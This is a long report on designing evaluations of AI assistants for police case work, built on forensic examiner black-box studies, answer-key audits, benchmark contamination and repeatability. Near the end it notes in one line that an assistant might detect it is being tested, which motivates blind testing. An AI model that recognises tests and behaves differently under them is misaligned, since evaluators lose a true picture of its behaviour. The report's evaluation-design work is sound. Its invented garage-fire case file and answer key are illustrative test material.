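The surest way to know a test case's answer is to make the case yourself. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) describes a fingerprint collection built this way. Volunteers left marks on objects while researchers watched, so the source of each mark was certain. Building the collection of about 5,500 marks from 100 people took nearly four years and a federal grant of $616,407. Text is much cheaper, since an officer could write a short case file in a few days, but an invented case contains only the difficulties its writer thought of.

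An independent recording can settle what somebody said or did. To check an interview transcript, the tester compares it with the recording, which takes at least as long as the interview did. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four AI systems on 27 published clips from British police body-worn cameras. Between 13.6 and 29.5 percent of the events the systems reported had no support in the footage. Even a supported event may not have happened as described, because the camera shows only the officer's viewpoint and publishers often trim the footage. Likewise, a recorded interview in which a suspect says he was in Leeds proves only that he said it.

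Sometimes later evidence reveals the answer, as when DNA tests contradicted FBI hair comparisons and the fixture list showed that Copilot had invented a football match. Such evidence can be very strong, but the tester may wait years for it, and the cases it resolves are unlikely to be typical. A conviction is weak evidence, since the error being tested for may have led to it. The tester also has to remove everything added to the file after the question arose, or the assistant can read the outcome there.

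The last way is to ask experts and use the answer they agree on. This is often the only option for an unclear recording, or for deciding which facts a good summary must include. It is also the least safe, because the experts can make the same mistake as the system. Four examiners wrongly agreed that Brandon Mayfield had left the print on the bag in Madrid. A tester who used their answer as the key would have given a program credit for making the same mistake.

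The risk is greater when experts start from a machine's answer. Two AI models drafted the list of events that Mustafa and Husain used as their answer key, and two people then corrected the draft against the footage. The researchers warn that people correcting a draft may overlook events the models missed and accept the models' reading of an ambiguous struggle. They did not report how many events the two people added, removed or changed. If the key omitted an event, a system that reported it would lose marks and one that missed it would not. Northmere's experts should therefore work from the source material, separately and before they see any assistant's answer, and the force should record how often they disagree.

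### Why easy cases give flattering results

Proficiency tests for fingerprint examiners had reliable answer keys, but the cases were too easy. In a typical test from the leading American supplier, 300 to 500 people each compare 11 or 12 crime-scene prints with prints from a few known people. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) reports that most participants get everything right. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* reports a survey of 198 examiners who had just taken one of these tests. They considered it relatively easy, and software rated the prints as high quality.

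Three lawyers from the public defender's office in Chicago took the 2018 tests with no formal training in fingerprint comparison. Max, Cavise and Gutierrez (2019), in *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing*, report that 33 of the lawyers' 36 answers matched the test's consensus result and that none was a false match. Public defenders have an interest in showing that such tests are weak, and three people is a small sample. Still, if lawyers without formal training can complete a test without making a false match, the test is weak evidence of how a trained examiner will handle a difficult print.

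Examiners are much more likely to make false matches on close non-matches, the lookalike prints from different fingers that caused the Mayfield error. Koehler and Liu studied a mandatory test of 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies that included two such pairs. According to the abstract in Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), 17 of 107 responses to the first pair (15.9 percent) and 27 of 96 responses to the second (28.1 percent) were false matches. Eldridge and colleagues point out that the first pair had already misled 11 of 124 examiners in one earlier study and 3 of 29 in another. By contrast, the FBI's large 2011 study, which used a broad mix of prints, found a false positive rate well below 1 percent.

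Neither kind of result is the error rate in ordinary work. Koehler and Liu chose their pairs because they were misleading, so we wouldn't expect examiners to be wrong 28 percent of the time on typical prints. To estimate the error rate in casework, a laboratory would also need to know how often close non-matches occur in its cases. They probably occur more often as databases grow, because a search of more prints is more likely to turn up a lookalike.

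Eldridge and colleagues show how to deliberately produce close non-matches, which are similar-looking prints from different people. Ten experts picked the areas of each volunteer's fingers and palms that seemed most likely to resemble somebody else's. Police laboratories then searched their databases for those areas and saved the closest prints from other people. Proficiency tests rarely include close non-matches, partly because finding them takes so long. Examiners had shared examples from casework for years, but nobody knew for certain that the prints in those examples came from different people.

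When an AI assistant searches case files, the search returns the passages that best fit the question, even if none of them contains the answer. If the suspect has no criminal record, for example, the best fit may be the record of someone else with the same name.

### Measuring difficulty

If two examiners both score 95 percent, but one of them had harder cases, that examiner is probably better. Item response theory is a family of statistical models, developed for school and psychological tests, that takes this into account by estimating the difficulty of each case and the ability of each test taker together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, both are numbers on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

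chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Suppose assistant A has an ability of 2 and assistant B an ability of 1.

| | Easy case (difficulty −2) | Hard case (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 98% | 50% |
| Assistant B | 95% | 27% |

Assistants A and B perform similarly on easy cases. If one police force tests A on equal numbers of easy and hard cases, A will score about 74 percent. If another force tests B only on easy cases, B will score about 95 percent and look much better, even though it is worse than A on both kinds of case.

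Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best explain all the answers. It treats a case as hard if strong test takers miss it, and a test taker as strong if they solve hard cases. This only works if test takers share some of the cases. Luby and colleagues applied the model to the FBI study, in which each examiner saw about 100 of 744 pairs. Examiners with nearly identical raw scores, between 94 and 96 percent, differed substantially in estimated ability. The researchers had left out the inconclusive answers, which were more than a quarter of the total, and treating them differently changes the estimates.

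A tendency to favour one answer can also distort a case's apparent difficulty. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) gives the example of a cautious person who says "different" whenever two faces are hard to compare. That person will do well on pairs of different people and badly on pairs of the same person, so the same-person pairs will look harder than they are. Similarly, an assistant that answers "no" when in doubt would make questions about a case file look harder than they are when the correct answer is "yes".

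Item response theory is of limited use to a force with one assistant, because a low score could mean either that the assistant is weak or that the test is hard. Northmere could give the same cases to several assistants and a group of detectives. Otherwise it needs another way to grade difficulty, and expert opinion is not very reliable. CSAFE's *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, a summary by a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, reports that fingerprint examiners overrated the difficulty of moderately hard comparisons and underrated that of very hard ones. Grading by measurable features is safer. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) describes how researchers used software to score prints from 0 to 100, calling those above 65 good, those from 45 to 65 bad and the rest ugly. Northmere can grade recordings by background noise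 and number of speakers, and case files by length and number of conflicting statements.

### Drawing cases from real files

PCAST wanted test samples to match real evidence in quality and to come from the relevant population. It pointed out that results from full, clean fingerprints don't show how often examiners go wrong on smudged partial ones. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) has the same limitation. It built a test for police language models from more than 8,000 official Korean police documents, which are a good source of questions with definite answers, but an assistant that does well on those questions could still struggle with a disorganised case file.

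Northmere should therefore start from its own files and choose them at random, because detectives would probably pick memorable cases. A purely random sample may contain few recordings in Polish or few long fraud cases, so the force first divides its files by crime type, language, audio quality and length, then draws at random from each group (stratified sampling).

These divisions matter because performance can vary greatly between them. Mustafa and Husain's best system scored 68.3 out of 100 for detecting events in recordings shorter than two minutes, 53.0 in those longer than five minutes, and 49.7 in recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise. Only three recordings were in the noisy group, so the last figure is rough. Carnegie Mellon University researchers tested AI-written police reports and found that error rates differed by product and by type of report, according to the Federation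 of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

Hard cases need to go in deliberately, because a random sample may contain too few of them to measure. At least four kinds belong in any test of questions about case files:

- Two people in the file have the same name.
- A witness makes a statement and later withdraws it.
- A witness denies that anybody made a threat, so the file mentions a threat that did not happen.
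- An officer asks a question that the file cannot answer.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers found a case of the last kind. The information they gave the AI recorded that nobody had taken an assault victim to a medical facility, but not why. The AI's report claimed that the victim had refused to go.

Adding hard cases makes the raw error rate too high, and Northmere can correct for this if it knows how common they are. Suppose the test has 200 ordinary questions and 200 hard ones. The assistant gets 20 of the ordinary questions wrong (10 percent) and 100 of the hard ones (50 percent), which makes 30 percent overall. Reviewers then look at a random sample of 1,000 questions that detectives have really asked, and find that 50 of them, or 5 percent, are hard. The corrected rate is:

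(0.95 × 10%) + (0.05 × 50%) = 12%

If 15 percent of real questions were hard, the rate would be 16 percent. The force should publish the separate rates too, because a unit that investigates large families with shared names will have more hard questions than a traffic unit will.

### Privacy

Real files contain the private details of victims, witnesses and people who were never charged. Luby and colleagues note that researchers rarely get access to casework, because of privacy or because the investigation is still open. Sending a file to an AI supplier adds the risk of a leak, because some free AI services train on what users type and could then reveal details in answers to other people. Calder and colleagues warn that if sensitive information leaks, a court in England and Wales might exclude evidence from the case on grounds of fairness. A police force that wants to test on real files therefore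 first needs legal clearance, and either a system that keeps the data within the force or a contract that bars the supplier from storing the data or training on it.

Building test cases can involve a lot of work, as Eldridge and colleagues' fingerprint project shows. Volunteers gave informed consent, and the researchers encrypted their data with keys that only the volunteers held. Police laboratories could contribute prints from their databases only if local law allowed it and their lawyers agreed, and the laboratories first removed names, dates of birth and other details.

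Removing names from a case file is harder, because it can also remove what makes the case difficult. If two people in the file are named Martin Hale and a clerk renames them "Person A" and "Person B", the assistant can no longer confuse them. Replacing each name with the same invented name throughout the file preserves the difficulty, because people who shared a name still share one. However, an unusual crime or an exact address may still identify someone.

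Mustafa and Husain avoided most of these problems by using public footage, but 24 of their 27 recordings came from news outlets. They acknowledge that the collection has too many serious, high-profile incidents and too few routine encounters. Researchers can instead invent the files.

### A case file with planted facts

Northmere writes a 12-document file about a garage fire, with 20 planted facts and all four kinds of hard case. Detectives will ask the assistant to summarise the evidence for and against the suspect, Martin Hale. Northmere marks 15 of the facts as essential to such a summary and uses asterisks to mark the other five as optional or irrelevant.

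| Document | Planted facts |
|---|---|
| Emergency call | 1. The caller reports the fire at 22:40. 2. One person left on foot.* |
| Fire investigator's report | 3. Someone started the fire with petrol. 4. It began at the back door.* |
| Statement by Anna Reid, the owner | 5. She dismissed Hale in January. 6. He never threatened her. |
| First statement by Paul Dunn, a neighbour | 7. He saw Hale run from the garage. |
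| Second statement by Dunn | 8. He withdraws this, because he did not see the man's face. |
| Interview with Hale, born in 1988 | 9. He denies being at the garage. 10. He says he was at his sister's flat until midnight. |
| Statement by Hale's sister | 11. He was at her flat that evening. 12. She went to bed at 22:00. |
| Phone records | 13. Hale's phone connected to a mast near her flat at 22:35. |
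| Petrol station log | 14. A man bought a can of petrol at 21:50. 15. He paid in cash.* |
| Criminal record | 16. A Martin Hale has a conviction for arson from 2009.* 17. That man was born in 1961.* |
| Insurance file | 18. Reid doubled her cover in February. |
| Laboratory report | 19. Hale's clothes had no petrol on them. 20. Police seized them four days after the fire. |

Suppose an assistant produces this summary, which is worse than a good one would be so that each kind of error appears:

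> A caller reported a fire at Anna Reid's garage at 22:40, and an investigator found that someone had started it with petrol. Reid had dismissed Martin Hale in January, and he had threatened her. Paul Dunn, a neighbour, told police that he saw Hale run from the garage. Hale bought a can of petrol at 21:50 and has a conviction for arson from 2009. He denies being at the garage and says he was at his sister's flat until midnight. His sister says he was there that evening, and his phone connected to a mast near her flat at 22:35. The laboratory found no petrol on his clothes. Reid had doubled her insurance in February.

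The summary makes 13 factual claims, of which ten are true.

| Kind of error | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1 of 13 claims | Nothing in the file identifies the man who bought the petrol |
| Reversed meaning | 1 of 13 claims | Reid said that Hale never threatened her |
| False link | 1 of 13 claims | The conviction belongs to the older Martin Hale |
| Omission | 3 of 15 essential facts | Dunn withdrew his identification; the sister was in bed by 22:00; police seized the clothes four days later |

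In the summary, 23 percent of the claims are false, and 20 percent of the essential facts are missing. All six errors are material, but not all of them count against Hale. The false claims and the missing withdrawal make him look guiltier, while the other two omissions make his alibi and the laboratory result look stronger than they are.

The sentence about Dunn is literally true, since he did tell police that. A detective who checked it against his first statement would find it accurate, and would have to read the second to learn that he withdrew the claim. Northmere also has to decide beforehand how to score the petrol. Under its rule, the summary has stated the purchase, which is fact 14, and invented the buyer. Without a written rule, one reviewer might count only an invention and another an invention plus an omission.

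Testers can also write direct questions about the same file. If a detective asks who bought the petrol, the right answer is that the file does not show who did.

A file like this is easy to score but much tidier than a real one. Real files can run to thousands of pages, with duplicates, missing attachments, bad scans and handwritten notes, and their contradictions are often accidental. If a language model wrote the test file, the prose might also be unusually easy for another language model to read. Houston's forensic laboratory faces a similar problem when it makes mock evidence. Northmere can make its test more realistic by hiding the 12 documents among hundreds of irrelevant pages. It can also compare the assistant's results on invented files with those on a smaller number of real ones.

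### When the answer key is wrong

Recent tests of AI in other fields show how often experts get the answer key wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished research problems that physicists supplied with their own solutions. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at first counted as errors, but when the physicists checked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions and the model's answers were right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other questions were ambiguous, so the researchers changed the key to accept more than one answer.

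Older physics tests had more serious problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers marked wrong in six of these tests. In the three tests drawn from public sources, only 4 of the 152 apparent errors reviewed were the model's. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers, or automatic graders that could not recognise a correct answer in a different form. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

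An answer key can contain errors even after careful review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each of which three software engineers checked before OpenAI released the set in 2024. An automatic test decides whether a model's solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them (about 82). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task didn't ask for.

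An answer key for Northmere could be wrong in both ways. If it accepted only "22:40", it would reject "twenty to eleven", and if it required the caller's name as well as the time, it would fail a correct answer about when the call came in.

These audits looked mainly at answers marked wrong, where a faulty key lowers a model's score. On four of the six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They would have missed any wrong key that matched the model's answer, so this kind of audit tends to raise the score. Northmere's reviewers should check every answer that disagrees with the key and a random sample of those that agree, without knowing which answer came from the assistant. If they change the key, they should rescore every system that took the test.

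### Leaked test items

Even a correct answer key is little use if the assistant has already seen the answers. The problems in SWE-bench Verified came from public software projects, which AI companies use to train their models. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including itself, and found that all of them could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task and the exact fix. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training.

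Famous cases are an obvious risk in tests of police work because an assistant can answer from news reports instead of the evidence. Given the Mayfield file, it could name Ouhnane Daoud without reading a page. Mustafa and Husain warn that models may also have seen their footage or the press coverage of it. Keeping a test unpublished reduces this risk, but Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak because some of their physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

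Northmere should keep its test files off the internet and hold some back for later use. It can also write new versions of old files, with different names, times and outcomes. If the assistant does much better on the old versions than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably seen the old ones before.

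## Running a black-box study

Once the test cases and a checked answer key are ready, a tester has to decide who answers which cases, under what conditions, and how to handle missing answers. The FBI and Noblis had to make these decisions too for the fingerprint study they published in 2011, and later forensic studies copied much of their design.

### The 2011 fingerprint study

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) used 356 latent prints, the often faint or smudged marks that fingers leave on objects. The prints came from 165 fingers of 21 people under controlled conditions, so the researchers knew the source of each one. Fingerprint specialists chose them from a much larger pool to cover a broad range of quality, including some that were probably too poor to use. The researchers combined them with 484 prints of the kind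 police keep on record to make 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers.

The team searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people and built the different-source pairs from the difficult comparisons that the search produced, because pairs picked at random would have been too easy. Examiners therefore faced the kind of lookalike that caused the Mayfield error.

The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience. Most had volunteered, though some employers encouraged or required their staff to take part. Each examiner received about 100 pairs drawn at random from the 744, which kept the work manageable while still covering many kinds of print. An average of 23 examiners judged each pair, so the researchers could see whether an error came from a hard print or from one person's lapse.

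The software first showed the latent print alone, and the examiner decided whether it was good enough to use. If it was, the second print appeared, and the examiner chose between identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) and inconclusive. Examiners had several weeks, could not return to earlier pairs and knew their results would stay anonymous. No second examiner checked their answers, although laboratories normally have one verify an identification. The error rates therefore describe individual decisions, not a laboratory's final reports.

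Examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Five examiners made these errors, one of them making two, and no two examiners made an error on the same pair. Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanised metal, and the treatment that made such prints visible often turned the ridges light instead of dark. Only 18 percent of the latent prints in different-source pairs had this combination of surface and treatment. Difficulty ratings were a poor guide to the errors, since the examiner rated the comparison as difficult in only two of the six cases.

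False negatives, where an examiner excluded the true source, were much more common. They made up 7.5 percent of same-source comparisons, and 85 percent of examiners made at least one. In a background survey, 65 percent of participants had said they were unaware of having wrongly excluded a print since their training. Many laboratories did not routinely verify exclusions, so an examiner might never have learned of a wrong exclusion made in casework.

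The researchers also asked how often a second examiner would repeat a wrong exclusion. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 percent of all same-source pairs shown, including those with unusable prints. If the errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same true source in 5.3% × 5.3%, or about 0.3 percent, of cases. The researchers estimated that this happens in 0.85 percent of cases. The rate is roughly three times as high because some pairs misled many examiners. One known print was so distorted that 15 of 18 examiners excluded it. A second opinion still helps in such cases, but less than it would if errors were independent.

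### Whether examiners repeat their decisions

About seven months later, the same team gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs each that they had already judged, without telling them the pairs were repeats. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that examiners repeated 89 percent of their identifications and 90 percent of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became inconclusive. Examiners repeated only 69 percent of their identifications on comparisons they had called difficult, compared with 92 percent on the rest.

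Much of the disagreement between examiners was over borderline prints, on which the same examiner sometimes gave different answers on different days.

Examiners repeated their errors less often than their correct answers. The researchers retested four of the six false matches, and no examiner made the same one again. Examiners repeated 68 of 226 wrong exclusions, or 30 percent, while the researchers estimated that a different examiner would have repeated about 19 percent. A recheck by the same examiner months later would therefore have caught 70 percent of these errors, and an independent check by a different examiner about 81 percent. The different examiner does better partly because wrong exclusions come disproportionately from examiners who make many of them, and a randomly chosen colleague is likely to make fewer.

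### Repeating the study with a larger database

By the 2020s the FBI's database had grown, and its search programs had become much better at finding similar prints. This raised the concern that examiners now faced prints from different people that were harder to tell apart than in 2011, according to FBI Laboratory and Noblis' *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), the call for participants in a new study. Despite the year in its title, the study was still taking responses in May 2023. It was open only to examiners who had done casework for an American government agency, directly or as a contractor, in the previous two years.

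Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, report results for 156 examiners, each assigned 20 same-source and 80 different-source pairs from a pool of 300. In the 2011 study, about two-thirds of the pairs examiners saw were same-source. The new mix is closer to what an examiner sees after a database search, which returns many candidates, at most one of whom left the print. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, add that participants did not know the proportion of same-source pairs and that some never finished.

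Examiners wrongly matched 0.2 percent of the different-source pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2 percent of the same-source pairs. Again, no two examiners made the same false match, but 15 percent of the wrong exclusions were made by more than one examiner.

One participant made 13 of the 23 false matches, according to *Episode 282* (2025), a fingerprint podcast that discussed the study. That person was given about 80 different-source pairs and falsely matched roughly one in six. The other 155 participants made ten false matches in about 11,300 pairs, or 0.1 percent. Without this person, the study would have reported about half the false positive rate, and with two such people it would have reported a much higher one. In the 2011 study, no examiner made more than two false matches.

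### Reconciling the published rates

Counted the same way, the false negative rate was 5.3 percent in 2011 and 4.2 percent in 2025. The 7.5 percent figure for 2011 has a different denominator, because it leaves out the latent prints that examiners rejected as unusable, which the other two figures include.

A third method also drops the inconclusive answers. Eldridge, De Donno and Champod (2020), in *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons*, recalculated the 2011 rates this way, and the published breakdown of responses allows the same calculation for 2025. The 2025 false-negative rate is then 4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 62.6), where 62.6 is the percentage of same-source pairs that examiners correctly identified.

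| Errors divided by | False positives, 2011 | False positives, 2025 | False negatives, 2011 | False negatives, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs shown | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Pairs with a usable latent print | 0.1% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Identifications and exclusions only | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 6.3% |

Wrong exclusions fell on every measure, by a fifth to more than half. That does not prove that examiners improved, because the prints and participants were different. The false positive rate rose slightly, but one person could easily have caused the increase. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database had made false matches more common.

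People also confuse the false positive rate with the share of identifications that are wrong. The 0.1 percent rate from 2011 meant one error in every 1,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers. Zarwell and Dutton, in their history for the National Institute of Justice, describe it as one error in every 1,000 identifications, but about two in every 1,000 identifications were wrong. They make the same mistake with exclusions, reporting nearly 8 errors in every 100 when the correct figure was about 11. The share of identifications that were wrong was higher in the 2025 study, at about 13 in every 1,000, mostly because the test contained many more different-source pairs.

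A supplier could make the same substitution with an AI assistant. If the assistant wrongly reports a threat in 1 percent of the files that contain none, that does not mean 99 percent of the threats it reports are real.

### Palms, firearms and digital evidence

Palm prints make up perhaps 30 percent of the comparisons in forensic laboratories, but nobody had measured their error rate separately. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), a large police study, had combined palms with fingers and chosen its different-source prints at random. Eldridge and colleagues instead searched a database of about 25,000 palm records for lookalikes and gave each participant 75 pairs. Eight participants made 12 false matches, or 0.7 percent of definite answers on different-source pairs, and there were 552 wrong exclusions, or 9.5 percent of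 definite answers on same-source pairs. The researchers had expected more wrong exclusions than with fingers, because a palm gives examiners a much larger area to search and it is often unclear which way up the mark goes. The rate of wrong exclusions was higher for palms than for fingers if inconclusive answers are included in the total (8 percent against 7.5 percent), but lower if they are left out (9.5 percent against 14.2 percent).

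After PCAST's criticism of firearms analysis, the FBI and Ames Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, ran a large study of it. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report that 173 volunteer examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases from three types of firearm. The estimated false positive rate was 0.7 percent for bullets and 0.9 percent for cartridge cases, and the false negative rates were 2.9 and 1.9 percent. The most useful finding was that ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false matches on bullets. The other 163 might also have made false matches if given more comparisons, since each examiner judged only about 16 different-source pairs of bullets on average. But the researchers' statistical tests strongly suggested that examiners differed in their chance of error, so a court learns little about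 an individual examiner from the average rate alone.

Digital forensic examiners' work is closer to an AI assistant's, because they search for facts instead of judging whether two items match. *Results from a black-box study for digital forensic examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen et al., 2022) describes how NIST had volunteers examine a simulated phone and a simulated computer and answer questions about their contents. NIST knew the answers because it had made the evidence. Northmere can use the same format for its invented case files.

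### Volunteers and missing answers

Courts have treated the results of black-box studies as error rates for whole professions. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, argue that the studies cannot support that use, because participants chose to take part and many did not finish.

People who volunteer for a test of their skill may be better at the job than those who don't. Some studies also restrict who can volunteer. The FBI and Ames study accepted only members of the firearms examiners' professional association who worked in accredited American public laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a legal database and found that only 38 percent were both current members and public employees. The sample of CVs was not representative either, but it shows that courts hear from many experts the study would have excluded.

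About a third of the people who signed up for the 2011 fingerprint study, the palm study and the firearms study are missing from the results. Those who remained in the 2011 study answered almost everything, but active participants in the palm study left more than a quarter of their comparisons unanswered, and those in the firearms study left about 35 percent unanswered across all its stages. The researchers calculated error rates from the answers they had, which is reliable only if the missing answers would have been about as accurate as the rest. If examiners skip the comparisons they find hardest, the published rate will be too low.

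Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in the palm data. The original researchers had linked four examiner characteristics to higher error rates, including working outside the United States. Among the 49 examiners who skipped more than half of their comparisons, 29 percent worked for foreign agencies, compared with 19 percent of all the examiners analysed. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. The result was similar for examiners from unaccredited laboratories, but the other two characteristics showed no clear connection with skipping. This is modest evidence, and a firmer answer would require the list of comparisons each examiner skipped, which the palm researchers declined to release.

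Khan and Carriquiry simulated a firearms study to show how much unanswered comparisons could distort an error rate. They assumed that ten examiners were wrong more than half the time and that participants left blank 87 percent of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The false positive rate was 0.7 percent among the answers participants gave, as in the real study, but 3.6 percent across all assigned comparisons.

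The FBI later released some of the firearms data, and the pattern differed from the simulation. As Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge, every false match came from an examiner who had answered every comparison. The simulation still shows that the true error rate can be much higher than the published one, but it is not evidence that this happened. The released data do not settle the question either, because they omit the unanswered comparisons.

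Researchers who run these studies usually reply that examiners skip comparisons because they are busy. Khan and Carriquiry answer that a busy examiner may well do the quick, easy comparisons first. On the use of volunteers, Ulery and colleagues said in 2011 that a representative sample was impracticable because nobody has a list of all fingerprint examiners in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry accept that this is difficult, but say researchers could at least invite a random sample of a professional association's members.

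Volunteers may not always be the most accurate examiners. The 72 examiners who took the 2012 retest had wrongly excluded 8.8 percent of same-source pairs in the original study, compared with 6.4 percent for the others. They had not seen their results, so they could not have been returning to improve on a bad score. Volunteering may therefore bias an error rate in either direction, and researchers cannot correct for this without knowing something about those who did not take part.

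Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, raise a different objection. Fingerprint examiners follow the same broad sequence of steps, but they have no common rule for how many features they need or when to stop. A black-box study therefore measures a mixture of personal methods, and nobody can say which method produced the low error rate. They would like more controlled experiments on particular procedures and fewer large black-box studies. An AI assistant is easier to test than a profession in this respect, because others can know which system produced the result as long as the tester records the version and settings.

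### Running the design on AI

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran a test of this kind on AI products that lawyers buy for legal research. The Stanford-led team published its plan in advance (preregistration), which makes it harder to adjust a study after seeing the results. They put about 200 legal questions to each product, including some based on a false premise, and scored the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. The general-purpose model GPT-4 did worse, so searching a legal database helped, but much less than the suppliers' advertising had suggested.

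An early version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected that this was the wrong tool for many of the questions, and the researchers added its Westlaw research assistant after gaining access to it. Westlaw's assistant had the highest hallucination rate of the three commercial products.

The team tested the 2024 versions of the products, so its percentages are out of date. The method is less dated, especially the advance plan and the questions with false premises.

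Once the questions and answer key exist, testing software takes much less time and effort than testing people. The FBI and Noblis had to limit how much they asked of 169 busy professionals, but Northmere can put all of its questions to the assistant overnight. It can also start a new session for each question so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Fatigue and self-selection by volunteers don't skew the results, and every question can go to the same version of the assistant.

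However, extra copies of an assistant are less useful than extra examiners. The 169 examiners in the 2011 study had different training and experience, and a second one would have caught every false match. Copies of one model have all learned the same things from the same data. Suppose Northmere's assistant always gets the same 50 of 500 questions wrong. If the force runs 20 copies, it will collect 10,000 answers with 1,000 errors, and the error rate will still be 10 percent. The extra answers will not help the force predict how the assistant would do on other questions. The copies also cannot catch each other's errors, because they are all wrong on the same 50 questions. Two examiners who were each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, would both be wrong on only 1 percent of the questions.

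Northmere should therefore spend its money on more case files and more kinds of question. It should also vary the people asking, because detectives word their questions differently. For example, it could pick 40 detectives at random from the staff list and give each of them 50 of the 500 questions to put in their own words. That would produce 2,000 questions, with an average of four wordings for each original. If it asked for volunteers instead, it would probably get detectives who already like the assistant and know how to use it.

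With this design, Northmere can separate three sources of error that look the same in an average. If the assistant gets a question wrong in every wording, that points to a weakness in the assistant or a flaw in the file. If it gets the question wrong in only some wordings, guidance or fixed questions may solve the problem. If most of the errors come from one detective's questions, as most of the false matches in the 2025 fingerprint study came from one participant, that detective may need training.

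Missing answers are also a problem in tests of AI. A long file may exceed the assistant's limit, an upload may fail, or the connection may time out. Suppose Northmere asks 1,000 questions and gets 940 answers, of which 47 are wrong. The error rate among the answers is 5 percent. If the 60 unanswered questions all concern very long files, and the assistant would have got half of them wrong, the error rate for all 1,000 questions would be 7.7 percent.

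Unlike the forensic researchers, Northmere can rerun a failed question and see what the assistant answers. It should still publish the number of failures, since detectives will encounter them too. An explicit "cannot tell" counts as an answer, and Northmere scores it under the rules it has already written.

### Asking the same question again

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Northmere also has to measure repeatability, as the 2012 retest did for fingerprint examiners. This requires repeating each question word for word. If the assistant answers one detective's wording correctly and another's wrongly, the cause may be the wording or chance, and only exact repeats can show which.

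An assistant can score well on one try even if its answers are unreliable. Suppose Northmere asks each of its 500 questions five times, in the same words.

| Type of question | Number | Expected right on one try | Expected right all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 425 | 425 | 425 |
| Answered correctly half the time | 50 | 25 | 1 or 2 |
| Always answered wrongly | 25 | 0 | 0 |
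| Total | 500 | 450 (90%) | about 427 (85%) |

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. When the assistant is right only half the time, its answers will usually disagree, so Northmere could have it answer important questions several times and warn the detective if the answers differ. Examiners in the fingerprint retest were similarly least consistent on the comparisons they had called difficult. But repeating the question would give no warning on the 25 questions that the assistant always gets wrong. If it gives the same false answer each time, a detective who asks again to make sure will become more confident in the mistake.

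## Hiding tests in ordinary work

The examiners in the black-box studies all knew they were being tested. Northmere's 40 detectives would know too, and an AI assistant given 500 questions about invented cases might also detect that it was being tested. A blind test avoids this problem, as long as neither the detectives nor the assistant recognises it.

### Why a declared test can mislead

Psychologists call it the Hawthorne effect when people change their behaviour because they are being observed. An examiner who knows about a test may take extra care, or may call a hard comparison inconclusive to avoid a mistake. Either reaction can make the measured error rate too low.

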